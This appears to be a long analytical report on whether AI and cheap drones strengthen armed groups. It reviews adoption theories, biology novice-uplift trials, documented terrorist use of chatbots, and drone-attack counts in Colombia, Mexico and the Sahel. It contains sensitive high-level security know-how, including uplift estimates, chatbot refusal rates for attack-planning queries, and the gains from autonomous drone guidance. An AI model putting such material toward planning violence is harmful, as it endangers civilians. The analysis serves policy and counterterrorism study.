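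Patrons can also give a group a weapon that it could not have developed itself. In 1986, Afghan fighters shot down three Soviet helicopters with four Stinger missiles, according to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book published by INSS, an American defence research institute. The Stinger was a product of closed innovation, and the fighters had it because the United States government chose to supply it.

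### Money and the ability to reorganise

Actors with access to the same technology do not benefit equally from it. Cronin recounts that Germany had better radar than Britain at the start of the Second World War, but Britain built radar into every part of its air defence. American submarines had sonar, and their commanders had trained in peacetime to stay submerged and attack by sound, but this worked badly against merchant convoys. One study she cites found that sonar directed only 31 of 4,873 known American submarine attacks, and the navy dismissed 30 per cent of its submarine commanders in 1942.

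In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Expensive innovations that fit existing routines tend to strengthen rich, established powers, while cheap ones that require a different kind of organisation can help newcomers, who have fewer habits and entrenched officers to overcome. Horowitz judged an organisation's ability to change partly by its age, its willingness to experiment and how narrowly it defined its main task.

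He included suicide bombing among his cases because it costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits, prepares its members and justifies itself to supporters. Newer groups such as Hamas adopted it, while older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA, did not. Contact with groups that already used it helped it spread. For such groups, organisation and finding willing people were much bigger obstacles than money.

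Horowitz's statistics support a link between a group's age and whether it adopted suicide attacks, but the groups also differed in other ways. The Irish and Basque groups depended on communities that might have been repelled by such attacks, and their aims and beliefs differed from those of Hamas. The evidence therefore supports the theory's list of obstacles better than it supports any estimate of how large each obstacle is.

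### Institutions and stakes

In *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), the political scientist Stephen Biddle asks why some armed groups fight much as regular armies do, while others can manage only ambushes and raids. Troops who mass in the open are easy targets for modern weapons, so a force that wants to hold ground has to disperse, hide and still act together. That takes training, discipline and trust between units. Biddle argues that a group's internal politics determine whether it can do this. It needs institutions that do not depend on one leader's personal ties, and its leaders must believe that the stakes are high enough to justify the sacrifices. A group without such institutions and motivation gains much less from better weapons.

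Biddle's best-known case is Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that fought Israel in 2006. Its fighters defended villages in southern Lebanon from prepared, concealed positions, and some held on at close range where guerrillas would usually have withdrawn. Biddle attributes this to Hezbollah's formal chain of command and to its leaders' view of the war as a serious threat to the movement. He contrasts Hezbollah with the Mahdi Army, an Iraqi Shia militia built around the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, which had looser discipline and fought less skilfully.

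The theory fits the estimates discussed above, in which leadership and morale mattered more in past battles than superior technology. But it rests on a few detailed cases, and in Hezbollah's case the possible causes are hard to separate. Iran had supplied both modern anti-tank missiles and years of training, and a patron's instructors can help build institutions as well as skill. Biddle's argument is more persuasive as a claim that weapons alone are not enough than as proof that they matter little.

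### Which analogy fits AI

Frontier AI is costly to develop, but a model is cheap to copy once its developer has published it. Orwell's rule gives no clear answer for AI because it is based only on the cost of making a weapon. The atomic bomb resembles AI only in being costly to develop. Even a country that knows how to build a bomb has to produce more material for each new one, while another copy of an open-weight model costs almost nothing.

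The Kalashnikov is the closest of the weapons discussed here to an open-weight model. One powerful organisation paid for the design and let others reproduce it, and it could not later take the copies back. But the rifle needs factories, ammunition and someone to carry it across a border, while a model needs computers and does no harm until someone acts on its output or connects it to a machine. A rifle from the 1950s can also still kill a soldier who has a new one, whereas an old model may be of little use against an opponent who uses a better model to find its weaknesses.

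Superpower aid is a better comparison for models that companies keep on their own servers. The company can cut off access, which could leave a force that depends on it in the same position as the rebels and governments that lost their patrons around 1991. But the superpowers generally knew whom they were arming, whereas an AI company may be serving a violent group without realising it.

For governments, the railway is a useful parallel to AI. Data centres are also large, fixed and expensive, and an owner that can run many thousands of copies of a model at once may gain far more than a group with a single computer. But railways made governments want more soldiers, while AI may let them manage with fewer.

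Dynamite and AI both have a civilian market and many uses. Cronin contrasts AI with the secret project that built the atomic bomb, because private companies lead AI research. But private research is not necessarily open. A few rich companies that keep their best models to themselves have little in common with the tinkerers of the 1880s, even if the people who later adapt a published model resemble those tinkerers.

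Cheap copying also makes the obstacles that Horowitz and Biddle describe more important, since a group that can easily obtain a model must still reorganise itself to use it. But both theories treat technology as something an organisation has to absorb, whereas a capable model, unlike dynamite, may be able to help run the organisation by drawing up training plans and keeping a quartermaster's accounts. Organisation will be less of a barrier than it was for earlier inventions if this help lets a badly run group perform like a well-run one, but the gap between disciplined groups and the rest will widen if disciplined groups make the best use of it.

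## What AI can teach an armed group

Whether AI can make up for a group's weak organisation depends partly on how well its members can learn from a machine. To fight competently, a person has to find information, make a plan, train, practise, and work out why things went wrong. An expert teacher helps at every step, but a language model can replace that teacher much better at some steps than at others.

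### From information to competence

Unlike a manual, a human mentor can answer follow-up questions and adapt advice to a plotter's situation, but the mentor may turn out to be an informer. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines a mentor's flexibility with the secrecy of working alone. They also note that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, so information was probably seldom what plotters lacked most.

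Planning also consists largely of reading, comparing and writing, which language models do well. Newsbomb's *Εφιαλτική έρευνα ασφαλείας* reports a US Government Accountability Office finding that each of four leading chatbots could produce an attack plan that independent experts thought could cause real harm. Expert approval of a written plan is still weaker evidence than the plan succeeding despite alert guards and nervous accomplices.

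A model can write a training course, translate it and answer recruits' questions at any hour. It cannot easily notice that a recruit freezes under fire, and it cannot make him turn up. Practice also requires ammunition, equipment, time and a place where the army will not look, none of which a model provides.

A model can suggest why a raid failed, but only from what the survivors noticed and reported. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the same difficulty in virology, where people cannot learn from a textbook alone how to see what went wrong in one experiment and fix it in the next.

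### The biology trial

The best measurements of how far a model can replace a teacher come from biology, because governments and AI companies fear that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models.

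People with little training also do much better on such tests when they have AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI beat novices who had only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists the novices' gain in accuracy as about fourfold. But the novices did not get as much out of the models as they could have. On one virology test, Hindustan Times reports, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

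*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this knowledge carries over to work done by hand. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

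Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This small difference could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI. The AI group also got further through most procedures, even when they did not finish.

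After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and a benefit large enough to matter. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

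How participants used and rated their sources suggests why AI's benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because video shows how a skilled person moves their hands. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task than those who used it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

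The trial gave participants an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a would-be attacker might lack, but participants could not teach each other, as members of an armed group could. Such a group may need only one skilled member who can instruct the rest. If each of twenty people independently had the AI group's 5.2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about two in three. For the internet group, it would be about three in four, so pooling people helps a group with or without AI.

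### What newer models might change

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much help a model from late 2026 would give. Some of the failures now look like failures of those earlier models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with a design choice that required reading and computation but no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 31 used a design that could not have worked. Twelve of the other 29 succeeded.

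The low success rate on that task is therefore weaker evidence about manual skill than it first seemed. If all 60 had used a workable design and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable design may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important errors and coped better with poorly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but better answers to the old questions don't show that new novices would do better work.

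No later trial has settled the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by an AI developer, describes a test in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the sample was tiny, one result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the test compared two models, it is better evidence of whether Beam adds to the existing danger than of how much either model helps beyond an internet search. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

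Older studies give mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one laboratory study of eight people that found no evidence that AI helped, and another of ten whose results favoured AI but which was too small to be conclusive. In a test of Anthropic's models, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 about 1.7 times as high. The largest gains in the comparison come from studies of work on paper, but other studies of that kind found no significant benefit.

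Most of what fighters need to learn has nothing to do with viruses, so the trial is relevant to them mainly as evidence about teaching. AI seems to help more with tasks that have well-documented steps and mistakes a learner can see, such as basic first aid or routine maintenance, than with tasks that depend on quick reactions or on several people moving together. This is an inference from one laboratory, and a soldier's skills might be easier or harder to teach than laboratory skills.

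### How violent groups have used AI

Extremist groups first used generative AI mainly for propaganda. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) documents a move towards using it to plan attacks. Its cases include the vehicle attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the same day and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs that May. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports similar incidents and foiled plots in Canada, Israel and Finland.

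According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport has examined more than 30 cases in which people used AI to help plan mass-casualty violence, and the attacks killed over 70 people. In one case, a November 2025 attack near the Red Fort in Delhi, an engineer in the attackers' group used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. Brian Fishman, who runs strategic risk policy at OpenAI, told the inquiry that the number of cases was unsurprising because ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot.

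Fishman has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is partly right. When hundreds of millions of people use a product, some attackers will be among them, and investigators will find the conversations on their devices. The 70 deaths therefore occurred in attacks that involved AI, but AI may have caused far fewer of them. The same evidence included a test by the research group Tech Against Terrorism in which ChatGPT refused 48 per cent of requests for information on launching attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models. Refusal rates show how often a plotter can get an answer, but not whether the answer is useful.

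Kempkey and colleagues found limited evidence that AI had improved the outcome of the 2025 attacks. They cite David Wells's September 2025 review, which found no public case in which AI gave attackers an ability they could not easily have obtained elsewhere. Wells described terrorists' use of AI as slow to spread and mostly experimental. Under Cronin's theory, we would expect faster adoption, since chatbots are cheap, easy to use and commercially available. Broekaert and Clarke use her theory to explain why the New Orleans attacker scouted the area with smart glasses. The theory may be better at explaining why a tool appeals to attackers than how it affects the fighting.

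Most of these cases involve individuals or very small cells. The fullest account of an organised armed group comes from Cambridge University researchers, who interviewed dozens of former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that Boko Haram and its offshoot, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), have used AI since 2023. Fighters asked how to use captured weapons, make drone attacks more effective and plan raids. One former ISWAP member recalled that, after forces of 200 fighters suffered heavy losses, the group learned from AI-assisted analysis to send out smaller, better-coordinated units.

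That is the most interesting claim in the record because it concerns how a whole group corrects a failure, but it is hard to assess. Regular armies have taught their soldiers to disperse for over a century, and ISWAP's losses were already a strong sign that its fighters should do the same. Interviews years later cannot show what the commanders would have done without AI. If Biddle is right about what dispersed troops need, training small units to fight apart and still support one another was much harder than deciding to disperse them. Small Wars Journal, summarising Juelich's report on terrorists' use of frontier AI, similarly suggests that current models may help groups only with planning attacks and solving practical problems.

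### Secrecy and trust

Asking a chatbot on a company's servers for advice is less private than Kempkey and colleagues suggest. In September 2026, Hungarian police detained a 16-year-old boy from Győr who had discussed violent attacks and suitable weapons with a chatbot. The American company that ran the chatbot had alerted the FBI, which passed the warning to Hungary, according to 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026). HeadTopics reports that OpenAI alone referred more than 200 users to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 over credible and imminent attack planning.

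The companies also miss people. OpenAI suspended the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 after repeated questions about gun violence, but did not tell the police because it saw no imminent plan. The attacker killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer faces no such monitoring. But investigators can use AI too, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that it will strengthen counterterrorism as well as extremists, often in ways that reduce privacy.

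Trust is another limit. In August 2026 a British court heard the case of a 22-year-old man accused of trying to join Islamic State in Somalia. Prosecutors allege he travelled there, could not find anyone to bring him into the group, and asked a chatbot for help. He later made contact with two alleged recruiters, according to Axadle's *Man on trial in UK over alleged bid to join Islamic State*. He denies preparing acts of terrorism. If the prosecution is right, he still needed people who would vouch for him or at least risk answering him.

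Any volunteer for an armed group may be a police officer. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy at West Point, warns that chatbots could talk with potential recruits without a human recruiter. A group could then approach far more people, but it would still not know which of them to trust with a weapon, and police could use the same technology to pose as volunteers.

### Learning from people

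Armed groups have long learned from people who have already fought. Western jihadists who went abroad to fight provide some evidence that such experience is valuable. Research by Thomas Hegghammer, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found that at most one in nine came back and took part in a plot at home, but that plots involving these veterans were more likely to kill than plots without them. Some of the difference may come from commitment, because people who travel to a war are probably more determined than those who stay behind.

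The war in Ukraine now attracts people who want to learn about drones. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that men linked to Latin American cartels joined the country's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, small craft that a pilot steers through a live video feed. Kempkey and colleagues note that cartel drone attacks in Mexico had risen steeply before these reports, so training in Ukraine cannot explain the whole increase.

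Ukrainians have reportedly taught other groups as well. Before the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew the government in December 2024, Ukraine reportedly sent it about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest part in the overthrow, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019. Ukrainian personnel have also reportedly trained fighters of the Azawad Liberation Front, a mainly Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali. Mali broke off relations with Ukraine in 2024 over its alleged help to the rebels, but Ukraine denies supporting armed groups.

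Groups can also hire or recruit skilled people. Somalia's al-Shabaab recruited engineers for its drone programme, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Lawfare also reports that foreign fighters have spread expertise among African groups. Milnes (2026), in *Ai-enabled purple teaming for counter-drone security in Sahel*, reports that groups in the Sahel and Lake Chad Basin now control drones through an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot block. Forces in Ukraine had used that method earlier. In ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), Milnes and a co-author still describe more onboard guidance as a possible next step.

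A visiting instructor can demonstrate a skill, correct trainees, bring spare parts and introduce the group to suppliers. But instructors are few, have to cross borders and may be killed or arrested. A model can answer many fighters at once and remains available after the instructor leaves. The two may work best together, with a few veterans teaching the physical skills and a model answering routine questions afterwards. Kempkey and colleagues expect this combination but have not yet seen it. The combination would favour groups that already have good contacts over isolated newcomers.

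### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues' terrorism model, which multiplies the attempt rate by the success rate and the severity, can help combine these findings. They mainly ask whether more wars outside the great powers would make catastrophic terrorism worse. They consider three ways this could happen and judge how likely each factor in the model is to rise, first in the near term and then as AI advances. They use a British intelligence scale on which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent.

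| Pathway | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely in both periods | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | A realistic possibility, then likely | A realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

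In the near term, they expect human teachers to help plotters more than AI does, because a plotter with AI advice must still obtain materials, build a weapon that works and use it without being caught. They think AI agents could later help with these steps, since agents have already run chemistry experiments with robotic equipment, but they consider such systems weakest at deploying a weapon. They also say the risk of biological terrorism could be much higher than they estimate.

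The terms in the formula also affect each other, so attempts and success rates may not rise together. AI could increase harm while lowering the competence of the typical attacker. Suppose ten skilled groups each make one attempt, with a one in ten chance of killing 50 people. The expected death toll is 50. If AI encourages ten less able groups to try, each with a one in 50 chance of killing as many, the expected toll rises to 60 but the overall success rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent. Police may also catch many of the newcomers, especially if they planned their attacks on a company's chatbot.

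### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test of whether knowledge is what armed groups lack. By the mid-1990s it had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, a large fortune, its own laboratories and members with advanced scientific training. It tried several times to spread biological agents in Japan between 1990 and 1995, but nobody is known to have died from them. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin were deadlier, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Together, those two attacks killed far fewer people than Timothy McVeigh did with one principal accomplice.

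Money and educated members were not enough. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, argued that a lack of tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle. They also blamed the cult's strict hierarchy, which made it easy to start and pay for ambitious projects but distorted their development and made it hard to judge them honestly. The cult prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the hurry probably reduced the number of deaths. Police raided its compounds two days after the attack and arrested most of the leaders over the following weeks, so the cult could not turn the attack into a campaign.

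Aum is therefore good evidence that written knowledge was not enough, but weaker evidence that better advice would not have helped. A capable model might have found mistakes that the cult's scientists missed or were afraid to report. It might also help with organisation by keeping records, checking one team's work against another's and preparing work for people who seldom meet. These possibilities are the best reason to doubt that armed groups will keep failing at the same rate. The Boko Haram interviews describe commanders changing tactics after heavy losses, which may be a similar case.

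To learn from AI, an armed group must still give the model accurate information and act on unwelcome answers. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, surrounded himself with followers who had strong reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear, and he could have ignored a model as easily as a scientist. A less authoritarian group could benefit more, but it would probably already have been better at learning from its mistakes.

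## Drones, autonomy and the spread of air attack

An armed group that learns slowly can still buy better weapons. Hundreds of armed groups have acquired small drones in recent years and can now attack from the air, which few besides governments could do before.

### What a cheap drone replaces

Attacking from the air used to require an air force. A government had to buy aircraft, train pilots for years and maintain runways, workshops and fuel stores. Few armed groups could do this, so an army fighting rebels could usually expect to be the only side with aircraft. In Reuters' November 2026 investigation *En Afrique, des insurgés guidés par l'Ukraine combattent avec des drones*, the security adviser Niccola Milnes describes the sky as the one thing a state could always control.

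A small drone can do some of the work of an air force. For a few hundred dollars, a group can buy one that carries a small explosive to a target its pilot sees on a screen. The pilot stays at a distance and can fly again after losing the drone. A drone can also replace an artillery observer, a soldier who has to get close enough to the enemy to report where shells are landing. Heni Nsaibia, an analyst at ACLED, which records political violence around the world, told Reuters that drones also reduce fighters' exposure to ground combat and retaliatory air strikes.

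Small drones only partly replace conventional aircraft, because they cannot carry troops, feed a besieged garrison or drop a heavy bomb. CNAS (2024) found that most drones in Ukraine were small and so had only local effects. An analyst interviewed for *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) said that light payloads and poor munitions limit the damage drones do in Africa.

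The main requirement for a drone attack is people. Milnes estimates the preparation behind several attacks in the Sahel by adjusting Ukrainian training data to local conditions. On this estimate, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, needed about three months to prepare its first drone attack, in September 2023. Neither of the two explosives went off. In March 2026 Mali's Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) used about 25 drones and 18 pilots to attack an army camp at Gao. Milnes estimates that preparing for that attack took roughly 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, and that about 54 people supported the pilots.

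If each drone cost 500 dollars, all 205 would have cost about 100,000 dollars, far less than a single combat aircraft. But each pilot would have needed about 480 hours of training, or roughly three months of full-time work. The money and training needed for a single crude attack have therefore fallen much further than those needed for a coordinated one.

### How many groups use drones

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, and in 2025 they flew drones in at least 17 countries. Only ten groups used drones in 2020, according to *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, Dutch Caribbean News' reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

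The figure of 469 is cumulative, so a militia that used a drone once, in 2021, counts as much as a group that attacks with drones every week. The total would also keep growing even if fewer groups took up drones each year, which may already be happening. If 58 groups were new in 2025, the other 411 started earlier, at an average of at least 80 a year. The 2025 number is below that average, even allowing for the few weeks left in the year when ACLED published, although ACLED calls the growth since 2020 exponential. Many of the groups best placed to use drones may already have them.

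The ICRC survey counts far fewer groups with aerial weapons, about 45. It covers the weapons a group uses now and leaves out many gangs and small militias, so both figures can be right. About 45 is probably closer to the number of substantial groups with a lasting ability to attack from the air, and 469 to the number that have ever tried. ACLED's total also depends on how it divides fighters into groups. A war fought by scores of separately named village militias, as in Myanmar, adds far more to the count than a war fought by one large rebel army.

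Counts of attacks have other weaknesses. CTC Sentinel (2026) explains that ACLED puts air strikes and drone strikes in one category. This matters little for armed groups, which rarely own other aircraft. ACLED's reliance on published reports is a bigger problem. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warns that the counts are therefore probably too low and may reflect biases in reporting, but considers them good enough to show broad trends.

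Reporting bias can exaggerate a trend even when every year's count is too low. Suppose the true number of attacks doubles from 100 to 200, while the share that reaches the press rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The recorded number then rises fivefold, from 20 to 100. Such a change in coverage is plausible for drones, because the pilot's camera records each attack, armed groups publish the footage as propaganda, and editors have been much more interested in the subject since 2022. A series that begins in 2020 also misses an earlier wave, since Islamic State was already using drones in Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s.

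A night attack in Niger shows how uncertain a single entry can be. In January 2026 Islamic State Sahel Province attacked the main air base in the capital, Niamey, damaging at least three hangars and burning a helicopter. ADF Magazine reports that the group used nearly a dozen armed drones. *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* (Serwat, 2026) notes that other accounts mention only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, and Milnes adds that any drones may have been used only to watch the target. Serwat writes that this would have been the group's first use of an armed drone in Niger, but Dass attributes to the group a drone attack there eight months earlier that killed 64 soldiers.

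It is also unclear where non-state groups use drones most. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 per cent of these groups' drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. It also calls Myanmar the most active drone war after Ukraine. The two claims can be reconciled only if the army flew most of Myanmar's attacks or if the 90 per cent figure omits many of the rebels' attacks.

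Drones have spread to many more armed groups, but this has not reduced the share of fighting that involves states. ACLED found that government forces were directly involved in 74 per cent of violent events in 2025, the highest share since it reached global coverage six years earlier. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for much of this, so the figure is not evidence that states are winning their wars against rebels.

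### Colombia, Mexico and the Sahel

The series for individual countries show how quickly attacks can multiply, and how far apart two counts of the same violence can be.

| Place or group, and who counted | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, ACLED | – | – | – | 1 | 38 | 149 | – |
| Colombia, defence ministry | – | – | – | 0 | 61 | 333 | – |
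| Mexico, defence ministry | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 (first half) | – | – | – |
| Mexico, a study of late 2025 | – | – | – | 35 | 77 | – | – |
| JNIM, ACLED | – | – | – | – | under 10 | 81 | 96 (to October) |

Colombia has the clearest trend. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports two counts of drone attacks. ACLED's almost quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, and the ministry's rose more than fivefold. The ministry should miss fewer attacks than the press does, because it hears directly from its own troops, who were among the main targets. It also had a reason to stress the threat while it was buying anti-drone equipment. But better reporting alone could hardly explain a rise from one attack to 149. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and almost all the major armed groups in the country now seem to have armed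 drones.

The Mexican figures are much less certain. The best-known series, which Kempkey and colleagues use, comes from the defence ministry via CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* and totals 600 cartel attacks between January 2021 and June 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) reports that a University of Nebraska research centre, using ACLED data, found only 221 in the five years from 2021 to 2025. Latin Times cites a study that found 35 attacks in all of 2023, although the ministry had counted 260 by the end of June that year.

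Unreported attacks in remote districts might explain part of this gap, since cartels threaten the local journalists on whom ACLED depends. The ministry may also count each explosive separately, while ACLED would usually record a day's bombing of one village as a single event. Only 27 of the 221 incidents that ACLED recorded killed anyone, and 77 people died in total. According to CSIS, drones kill far fewer people than ordinary guns in Mexico and Colombia, but they spread fear. About 600 people fled one town in the state of Guerrero in 2023 amid constant drone attacks.

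Published totals for JNIM's drone attacks differ, even among writers who use the same data. Dass counted at least 17 by October 2025. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites an ACLED count of at least 69, and Serwat, who works at ACLED, gave more than 100 in February 2026. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 attacks by all African insurgents in 2025, fewer than ACLED records for JNIM alone.

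The most recent and complete figures, which ACLED gave Reuters in November 2026, show 187 JNIM drone attacks from 2023 to the middle of that month, including 81 in 2025 and 96 in 2026 up to October. That leaves ten for 2023, 2024 and early November 2026 together, which fits La Nouvelle Tribune's report, citing ACLED, of fewer than ten in 2024. Adding attacks by the FLA and its predecessors brings the total to about 235. Milnes's separate count, which also includes two Islamic State affiliates, is now close to that, at 245 incidents by July 2026.

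Growth in JNIM's drone attacks seems to have slowed. They rose from less than one a month in 2024 to about seven in 2025 and about ten in 2026. Milnes argues that the group has shown no new ability for over a year and relies increasingly on drones that drop an explosive and return, which saves its stock. Analysts quoted by Reuters saw more one-way attacks in 2026, so the group may be changing more than Milnes believes.

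### The capture of Kidal

On 25 April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked Malian and Russian forces in several parts of Mali at once. A photograph in Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) shows FLA fighters parading that day through Kidal, the main town of the far north. *Rebels Use Ukrainian Drone Tactics to Fight Russians in Mali* (Denton, 2026) reports that the FLA forced the Russians out the next day, and that Tuareg rebels then took towns and villages across three northern regions. In the south, JNIM killed the defence minister and brought fighting to the capital.

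Drones clearly took part. The FLA released footage of four strikes on Malian and Russian positions in Kidal. It also hit the site from which the army controlled its large Turkish-made drones, and briefly captured a control station there intact. The FLA had attacked the same site in October 2025. Damaging or capturing a control station can keep a far more expensive aircraft out of a battle without shooting it down, and this effect may have mattered more than the casualties.

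Four strikes are few for an operation of this size. Milnes attributes the small number to a shortage of operators and equipment and to unreliable machines. The true number may be higher, since a group has little reason to publish its failures and may not publish all its successes. The Russian withdrawal could also have had other causes. Two rebel movements were working together, and the army would have struggled to send reinforcements while there was fighting in the capital and the centre. Russia's Africa Corps had only about 2,500 men in the whole country.

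Tuareg rebels captured Kidal in 2012 without armed drones, and the army took it back in November 2023 with Russian mercenaries and large drones of its own. This suggests that the FLA could have taken the town without drones. Its drones probably made the attack quicker and reduced its losses, and they took away some of the army's advantage in the air. The army soon regained part of that advantage. Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* reports that air and drone strikes by the government's side rose from just under seven a week to nearly 16, and that Russian and Malian forces have retaken some of the lost territory.

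### What AI adds to a drone

Most of the drones in these counts had a human pilot. AI could change this by guiding a drone to its target, recognising the target, or letting one person control many drones.

An ordinary FPV drone needs a skilled pilot and an unbroken video link. Hills, distance or jamming can cut the link in the last seconds before impact, when the pilot needs it most. With onboard guidance, a drone can finish the attack after losing the link, so more drones hit and pilots need less training. Target recognition software also finds a vehicle or a person in the camera's picture without a pilot's help. A drone could then search an area that no radio signal reaches, but it could also mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

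The best estimates of what guidance adds come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Her report drew largely on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and developers, many of whom wanted to sell these systems or raise money for them. Nobody had assigned guided and unguided drones to pilots at random, so the software would look more effective than it was if the best units received the guided drones first, or used them only on easy targets in open ground.

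The baseline success rate is also uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. That implies a success rate of 20 to 40 per cent, about twice Bondar's figure, so guidance would improve results by a factor of roughly two to four instead of four to eight. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because a drone can reach its target without destroying it. Both are more than a year old, and the software has presumably improved since. A year before these estimates, CNAS found that people still piloted most drones on both sides.

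Even a two- to fourfold gain in hit rate would matter to a poor group. Milnes thinks armed groups in the Sahel are now short of drones rather than skill. A group with 50 drones that hits with one in five can expect ten hits. If guidance raised the rate to three in five, the group could expect 30 hits, as many as 150 drones would give it at the old rate. The advantage would last only until the army it was fighting had the same software.

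Controlling many drones at once, by contrast, mainly helps whoever owns many drones. Suppose a group has 18 pilots and 25 drones, as the FLA had at Gao, and a state has 1,000 pilots and 50,000 drones. If each pilot flies one drone, the state can put up 1,000 against the group's 18, a ratio of about 56 to 1. If each pilot could fly ten, the state could put up 10,000 but the group only 25, and the ratio would rise to 400 to 1. Under Lanchester's square law, the group's disadvantage would grow by even more than the ratio does. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and Milnes argues that no group could approach such numbers without industry or a state sponsor.

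### Whether armed groups have this technology

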